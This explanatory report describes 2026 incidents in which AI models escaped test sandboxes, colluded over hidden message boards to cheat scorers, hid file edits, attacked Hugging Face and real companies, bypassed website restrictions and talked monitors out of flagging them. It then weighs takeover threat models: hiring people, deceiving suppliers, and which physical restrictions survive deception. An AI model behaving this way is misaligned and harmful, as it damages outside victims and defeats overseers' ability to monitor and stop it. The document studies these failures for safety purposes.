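Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and its first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of an internet connection, such as public web addresses. This is only a rough measure of how common internet access is, because a transcript can contain a web address even if the model was offline, and many of the transcripts came from training and testing rather than from customers.

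An agent that can't log in to anything can't book a trip or repair a company's software, so confining it for safety makes it less useful and harder to sell. Confinement also costs money. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A rival that skipped the monitoring could run its models about 20% more for the same money. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems.

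OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and has proposed rules that would bind them all, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But agreeing to slow down together carries a legal risk. When Sam Altman backed a call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, his support helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

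Testers often switch off the filters that customers' versions have, because they want to know what a model can do at its most dangerous. They also have reason to allow an internet connection, which sometimes makes it easier to run a realistic test. As a result, the test environment may be almost the only thing restraining a company's strongest model.

### April: an email from a test

In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped from a restricted test computer and reached the internet. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that a researcher had told the model to try, and learned from an unexpected email that it had succeeded. The model then posted about its success on several obscure public websites without being asked.

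The escape was only partial. According to a footnote quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the test computer was separate from the system holding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mythos Preview showed no ability to reach any of Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, which it would need to run somewhere else. Anthropic described no harm to outsiders.

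The model had been told to escape, so the test is mainly evidence of what it could do. The unrequested posts are better evidence of what it was inclined to do, as are a few other episodes from its testing. In one, according to Futurism, it edited files without permission and then kept the changes out of the edit history.

### July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began a set of experiments in which it ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and cooperated to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

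These figures come from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent set up a message board after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it could tell they had cheated, so they spent days trying to make their answers look honest. Some volunteered to end their own runs to find out how the scorer worked.

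The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Hundreds of agents set about breaking into another company, and the reason they gave most often for joining was that they hoped to learn more about the scorer. They were trying to get a better mark on a test whose answers they could already produce.

Few of the agents seemed inclined to deceive people. Readers of the full report pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* that the agent that had opened the way into Hugging Face later vetoed a plan to use social engineering. Another agent identified the attack as malicious and did not take part.

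OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents took data from the platform and hacked four other services. OpenAI did not name those services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

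### Claude models with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth among records that its first search had missed. In every case, the model was looking for hidden information on a fictional target's computer and had been told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

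| Model | What it did outside the test | What it made of signs that the outside was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
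| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which ran on 15 outside systems, and got into a security company's database | Kept arguing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | First decided it was on a copy of the internet, then realized its mistake and stopped |

The incidents involved only seven runs. But the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, and the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months.

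Mythos 5's attack took persistence. The model looked for money to pay for a service it needed, found none, and worked out a free alternative. Anthropic thinks a person in the model's place would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

### September: the alarm worked and the shutdown didn't

In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, strengthened the barriers around its research systems, and designed them so that one breach alone would not give a model access to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

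On September 20, a research model got onto the live internet while working on a research question. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, apparently for help with its answer. OpenAI's argument that the run was safe had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

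The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and it took staff another two and a half hours to end the run by hand. Reports of the incident mention no damage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. It decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run instead.

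### Faulty test set-ups or persistent models?

One reading of these incidents is that people built the containment badly and can build it better. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a containment failure and that ordinary security practice still determines how such cases turn out. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It still believes they would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

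The design of the tests also pushed the models toward cheating. According to the LessWrong discussion, METR and Redwood estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym could not be hacked in the way the test required. An agent told to hack one of those programs had few options other than cheating.

The other interpretation is that capable models try to get around any restriction that keeps them from finishing a task. The Institute for Security and Technology had raised this worry in April, when it asked what a highly capable model would do with "a difficult goal, some autonomy, and imperfectly enforced constraints".

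Anthropic has since moved toward this second reading, and now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers reran the models from partway through the attacks with altered evidence. As in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Mythos 5 became more willing to admit possible harm but carried on. It stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that it was online. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic was probably lucky that it stopped the first time. Anthropic regrets having relied on what Claude said it believed.

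The problem has also appeared outside hacking tests. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Unlike a hacking test, looking up health statistics gives a model no reason to suppose that hacking is allowed. Other agents used access keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. An internal model published a researcher's private access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof.

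Models do respect some restrictions, however. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Newer models also do better, although how much better depends on the test. In Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 misbehaved about 30% of the time. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated puzzles, those two newer models had attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. Anthropic's version had no solution within the rules, which may explain much of the difference. The results suggest that a model can respect a limit nearly always when it has another way to do the job, but far less reliably when it doesn't.

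The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the second reading, in which some models will break a restriction when a task seems impossible otherwise. A small share of agents is enough to cause trouble. If one in 1,000 looks for a way out, a company running 20,000 will have about 20 looking, and if they can share what they find, they can all use a way out that one of them discovers.

Better set-ups would still have prevented much of this. The Claude models used a connection that somebody had left open, and a careful check beforehand would have found it. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, which no checklist would have included. As models get better at finding such flaws, developers will have to find them first.

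### What have the developers changed?

In October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its most capable models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its wider rules, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarizes. Anthropic has made changes too. The main measures address different failures:

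| Measure | Failure it addresses | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains models without live internet access | Models reaching outsiders before training is finished | Staff and customers later use the models online |
| OpenAI has teams of models try to break out | Flaws that people had overlooked | Flaws that those models miss or do not report |
| OpenAI monitors all activity by its research models | The week in July when it knew nothing of the attack | Conduct that the monitors misjudge |
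| OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, and output also stops if the control system fails | The failed shutdown in September | Anything the model does before the alert |
| Anthropic sets requirements for partners that test models without the usual safeguards | The connection that Irregular and Anthropic left open | Mistakes that satisfy the requirements |

If somebody had ordered the fast halt in September when they acknowledged the alert, the model would have had about 19 minutes online instead of more than two and a half hours. But a fast model can do a lot in 19 minutes. Fifteen systems ran Mythos 5's harmful software even though it was available for only about an hour.

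In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, as with the UK AI Security Institute's incident, because the model's arguments that everything was simulated convinced the monitor. Mythos 5 may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but its arguments had much the same effect as deliberate manipulation.

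The biggest gap in confinement is that the business model requires it to end. Once an OpenAI model passes a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and the company's systems, and after further tests the company can sell it. The offline period gives OpenAI time to find bad behavior before the model has much opportunity for it. According to EconoTimes, the company has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they could pass its safety requirements. But if the tests miss a problem, the model goes online with it. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how badly its models could behave in the July cases.

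OpenAI itself accepts that isolated computers cannot contain highly capable models on their own, and does not claim that its barriers are unbreakable.

### Who checks the developers?

METR and Redwood could see only part of what happened at OpenAI. Their agreement covered the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13 but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had cut off access to the model responsible for most of the activity, so they could not question it. But OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and invited them back twice when the first data proved incomplete.

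There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken a small part in the attack. One commenter on LessWrong cites METR's estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries sometimes understated what the agents had done. METR saw no sign that this was intentional, but relying on an AI that understates other agents' actions is a weakness much like that of Anthropic's monitor.

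Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Both companies have since made longer-term arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

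Assessors inside a company could catch problems that its staff miss or would rather not publicize. They address the gap that Anthropic's seven-month delay exposed. But they can't stop a model from escaping, and they depend on the company for access.

Governments have also begun to pressure developers. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This would extend outside scrutiny to companies that have disclosed less than OpenAI and Anthropic have. But the commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for companies' internal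 controls are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Neither the safety teams nor the auditors would by themselves limit how much access a company gives to the agents it sells.

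## How much could an AI do if people kept control of the physical world?

If people controlled the physical world, a hostile AI would find it hard to take over and even harder to survive without them. But it could get a lot done through people who thought they were doing an ordinary job. Physical restrictions therefore help most when they still work after the AI has fooled somebody.

### Why intelligence may not be enough

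The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues for relying on physical control in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023). He finds it plausible that AIs will match or surpass people at mental work and rapidly improve their own code. But he doubts that this would let an AI take over the world, because a takeover also requires workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them.

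One of his examples is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1939 that nuclear fission could power a new kind of bomb, he could not build one alone, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars over six years. President Truman then decided how to use the bombs. An AI that invented a weapon would also need help to build it, and might lose control of it to whoever helped.

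Lee also imagines sending a weapons expert back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. The expert would know how a gun works but would die long before making one. Lee thinks people are powerful because thousands of specialized trades supply each other with tools. He applies the same reasoning to the self-copying microscopic machines that Bostrom suggested a superintelligence might build. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible, and a factory for computer chips, which also have features a few atoms wide, costs billions of dollars.

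The AI would also need people to keep it running. Lee writes that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that depended on it. In 2023, few if any robots could repair a power line or replace a failing server, and robots themselves need repairs.

Lee accepts that an AI might trick gullible people into sending it money. But he thinks a takeover would require co-conspirators who worked for months or years and kept the secret from their friends and families. People trust old friends more than strangers, and an AI has no friends and cannot meet anyone in person. He concludes that an AI would need decades to take over, which would give people time to change course.

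### Lee's remedy and three cyberattacks

Lee proposes keeping the computers that run power plants, pipelines and other critical systems off the internet, with human workers on site. He wants people to keep command of drones and nuclear weapons. He also suggests automating cautiously, perhaps by giving self-driving cars a manual override or limiting how many are on the road.

To judge the danger, he asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important attacks on physical facilities in the previous 15 years. The expert named three:

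- In 2010, a computer worm slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium. Many people believe the US or Israeli government was responsible.
- In 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians. Workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers.
- In 2021, criminals attacked the billing system of the Colonial Pipeline in the US, which shut the pipeline for a few days and caused brief fuel shortages.

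Lee found this list reassuring. He wrote that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than a threat to human existence. Three attacks in 15 years would become 300, or about one every two and a half weeks, and each might leave two million people without power. That would be much worse than a nuisance, but Lee is probably right that humanity would survive it.

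Past attacks are a poor guide to what an attacker with bigger aims could do. These attackers wanted to delay a nuclear program, cause a blackout or collect a ransom, and none seems to have been trying to do as much harm as possible. An AI might also attack hundreds of sites on the same day, and there would be too few repair crews for all of them.

The cases also give mixed support to Lee's remedy. The Ukrainian workers recovered quickly because they could still run the grid by hand. But the Iranian plant was reportedly already disconnected from the internet, so somebody must have carried the worm inside, perhaps without knowing it. The pipeline closed after an attack on its billing system, so isolating the equipment that moves the fuel might not have kept the pipeline open.

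### How could a digital AI get hands?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer arguments like Lee's in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They write that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can. It can pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for their help, much as some crime bosses have run their organizations from prison.

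AI models have already brought people together in person. Some models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In another case, an AI that was not trying to gather a crowd led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to use robots. They think that software now limits robots more than hardware does, so a smart enough AI could do a lot with existing machines by hacking them or persuading people to give it control. Companies may also put AIs in charge of fleets of robots, in which case the AI might not have to do either. They add that a superintelligence might not need robots at all if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

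The comparison with crime bosses is weaker than it looks because a boss in prison has lieutenants who have known him for years and fear his gang. A newly escaped AI would have no such lieutenants. The Halloween crowd gave up only an evening. These examples don't show that an AI could keep helpers loyal for months.

But an AI would not need loyal, secretive helpers if it could divide its plan into ordinary paid jobs and the workers did not know what they were helping with. Most employees of the Manhattan Project, which built Szilard's bomb, did not know what they were making. However, a small group did know, and the government paid for everything and enforced the secrecy. An AI would have to find the money and coordinate the work itself.

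### People for hire

AI agents can already use software to hire people through RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026 and holds payments in escrow. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. The paper compares RentAHuman to services that pay people to solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, except that RentAHuman's workers can act in the physical world.

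*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires a person gains all of that person's physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with people face to face. One job on the site was to attend a meeting in person. Although a hired stranger is a poor substitute for an old friend, hiring people partly answers Lee's point that an AI cannot meet anyone.

So far, the site has had far more workers than jobs. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* counted just over 11,000 job ads, or about one for every 49 registered workers. The jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid someone to deliver beer. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The company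 has since moved on to experiments such as a laundromat managed by an AI, according to its profile at Y Combinator, which backs start-ups.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that an early study of the site found that agents were hiring through software and that abuse was occurring. It cautions that researchers need to study other sites over a longer period to establish how common this is. It also lists unanswered legal questions, including who is liable when an agent's instructions are illegal or dangerous.

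People who work through RentAHuman know their client may be an AI, but they may not know what the job is for. An AI agent could also hire people through an ordinary freelance site under its owner's name, and those workers might not know that an AI had hired them or what the job was for.

### Ordering a circuit board

Suppose a company has an AI agent run its greenhouse. The agent decides that it needs a custom circuit board to read the soil sensors and open the watering valves. Nothing about this is harmful, and many people could stop it:

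| Stage | Who or what could stop it | Would they know an AI was behind the order? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent designs the board | The staff who supervise the agent | Yes |
| The agent pays for it | The account's owner, by setting a spending limit or refusing approval | Yes |
| | The bank, if the payment looks fraudulent | Probably not, since the account is in the company's name |
| A factory makes the bare board | An engineer who checks the files for manufacturing faults | No |
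| A distributor sells the chips | Export rules, which cover some parts | No |
| Another firm solders the chips on | Staff who find the design odd or incomplete | No, and the agent can answer their emails |
| A courier delivers the board | Customs officers, if it crosses a border | No |
| An electrician installs it | The electrician, who can refuse unsafe work | Only if someone says so |
| | The greenhouse manager, who lets the electrician in | Probably |
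| The board takes control of the valves | A rule that only approved devices may control equipment | The rule applies either way |

Only people at the company know about the AI. The outsiders check whether the payment is good, the board can be made and the wiring is safe. They could all do their jobs well without knowing what the board was for.

If the board had a harmful purpose, the outsiders would see much the same order. Suppose each of the six outside checks (the bank, the three suppliers, customs and the electrician) had a 10% chance of stopping it. The order would get through 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time. If the AI could start again with new suppliers after each failure, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within three attempts. Suppliers could reduce this chance by reporting orders to someone who could link them, but only if they found the orders suspicious.

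A law could require agents to identify themselves when they order something, but a hostile agent could order under a person's name. The approval rule at the greenhouse is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to work out who designed the board. It would still fail if the agent persuaded the manager to approve the device.

The example also partly supports Lee's argument. Making one board takes a few weeks and involves several companies, while a new kind of weapon might require thousands of parts, many failed prototypes and a place to assemble them. Each order costs more money and gives someone else a chance to ask questions.

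### Do Lee's premises still hold in 2026?

Lee wrote that fully self-driving cars would probably arrive eventually. By 2025, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in driverless cars. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise then paused its driverless cars nationwide. Regulators can therefore stop a whole fleet, but only if its owner obeys them and still controls the cars. Lee's manual override might help if someone hijacked the fleet, but not in cars with no one inside to use it.

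His point about robots has held up better. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million factory robots in use in 2024, fewer than one for every 700 workers in the world. Most of them do a single job in a fixed place. Manufacturers were shipping humanoid robots by the thousand in 2025, far too few to maintain power grids and data centers. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that software is the main obstacle, a smarter AI could quickly make existing robots more useful, but factories would still need time to build more.

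Laboratories need less human help than they used to. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4 plan and run some standard chemical reactions on automated equipment, and people only had to move the samples between machines. Some companies run experiments that customers submit over the internet. Their staff can refuse a job but may see only one step of a larger project.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA are unusual because many of them check both the customer and the requested sequence for signs of danger. But much of this checking is voluntary. A 2024 US policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, but an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it.

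Lee welcomed a 2022 US commitment not to put AI in control of nuclear weapons and hoped that other countries would follow. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody checks whether countries keep these promises, and the promises still allow a person to base the decision on an AI's mistaken or dishonest analysis.

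People agree less about other weapons. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in February 2026. By its account, Anthropic would not let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government then declared the company a threat to the supply chain and banned it from federal contracts. If that is right, people pressed to loosen the restriction without an AI having to manipulate them.

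### What would an AI need to wipe out humanity?

In 2025, a three-person team at RAND, a research organization that has long studied nuclear war, examined whether an AI could cause the most extreme outcome, human extinction. The team's leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. It did not examine whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

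The team looked at nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change. It concluded that even launching all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive. Engineered diseases were a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but very large quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could, if the AI could get them produced without international monitors noticing.

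Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without people once society began to collapse.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. It also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

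The list supports Lee's strategy, since keeping people in charge of missiles and factories stops an AI from meeting the second requirement, and keeping robots scarce stops it from meeting the fourth. But persuasion could not only satisfy the third requirement but also help with the second, because an AI might gain control of a chemical plant by deceiving the people who run it.

Causing extinction is also much harder than causing serious harm. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) notes that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Because an AI needs people to maintain its computers, as Lee points out, it has a reason to keep some people alive, but not to leave them in charge.

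Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would also reduce the danger from human attackers and accidents, and they do not depend on predicting what an AI will want. He does not conclude that people should stop developing AI.

### Limiting power instead of capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument for restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the concern should be an AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than its intelligence. They expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely. In their view, people would lose control only if those capabilities gave the AI enough power, so they want to prevent AI from gaining that power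 as it becomes more capable.

Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. Each AI should have only the access its task requires. Its actions should be reversible where possible, and automatic circuit breakers should stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They are skeptical of having a person approve every action, because the person tends to start approving actions without checking them, or else a competitor with looser rules wins the business.

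Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to give AIs responsibility only gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with a factory. In a later article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them just by improving its own design.

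The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that most such use is mundane. In a 2024 survey, only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

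The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AIs are close to human level, but doubts it would work against a superintelligence. It compares the problem to defending against Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. A good password stops ordinary criminals but not Mossad. Organizations with enemies like that also try to make sure their employees aren't secretly working for the other side, which is comparable to aligning an AI.

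Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends partly on a prediction about persuasion. They write that control is much easier if superhuman persuasion "turns out to be an unfounded concern", and they predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, but this did not test whether it could persuade people to act against their interests. Even if the prediction is correct, an AI could still get what it needed from the circuit-board suppliers, because they would be earning money in the usual way, not acting against their interests.

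Despite these disagreements, both teams agree in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centers. Both also say people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about how long such controls can work, and the AI Futures Project members expect them to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

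### Which restrictions still work if the AI fools someone?

Some restrictions depend on physical facts that a lie cannot change, while others depend on a person's judgment:

| Restriction | What happens if the AI deceives someone |
|---|---|
| A mechanical limit, such as a valve that opens when the pressure is too high | It still works unless someone alters the equipment |
| A scarcity of capable robots | The AI cannot talk robots into existence, but it could persuade people to build more |
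| Keeping controls off the internet | It still blocks remote attacks, but someone might carry in a device or add a connection |
| Workers who can run equipment by hand | They can recover from an attack once they realize what is happening |
| Checking DNA sequences | A false story does not change the sequence, but the check may not recognize every danger |
| Checking who a customer is and why they want something | It fails if the customer lies well, or is an honest person whom the AI has misled |
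| Requiring two people to authorize the use of a weapon | It fails if the AI misleads both, for example with the same false warning |
| Having a person approve each action | It fails if the AI misleads that person |

The restrictions that rely least on judgment are also the least flexible. A pressure valve works whatever people believe, but it can't separate useful medicines from harmful ones. When people want an AI to invent something, such as the technology Alice brings out of the box, someone has to decide whether to build it.

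Operators can still limit what a single deception achieves. If changing a power plant's controls requires a visit to the site, an AI trying to damage 100 plants has to fool people at all 100, and the first failure would alert the other plants. If all the plants accept updates from one supplier, the AI might need to fool only that supplier. Lee's advice to keep workers on site is therefore useful even against a very persuasive AI, as long as the workers do not all depend on the same source of information.

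Keeping automation gradual is the hardest of these protections to maintain, because companies have good commercial reasons to buy robots and let AIs run them. The protection may therefore erode without any AI deceiving anyone. Once robots can repair power lines, replace servers and fix each other, an AI will no longer need the people Lee counts on to keep it dependent.
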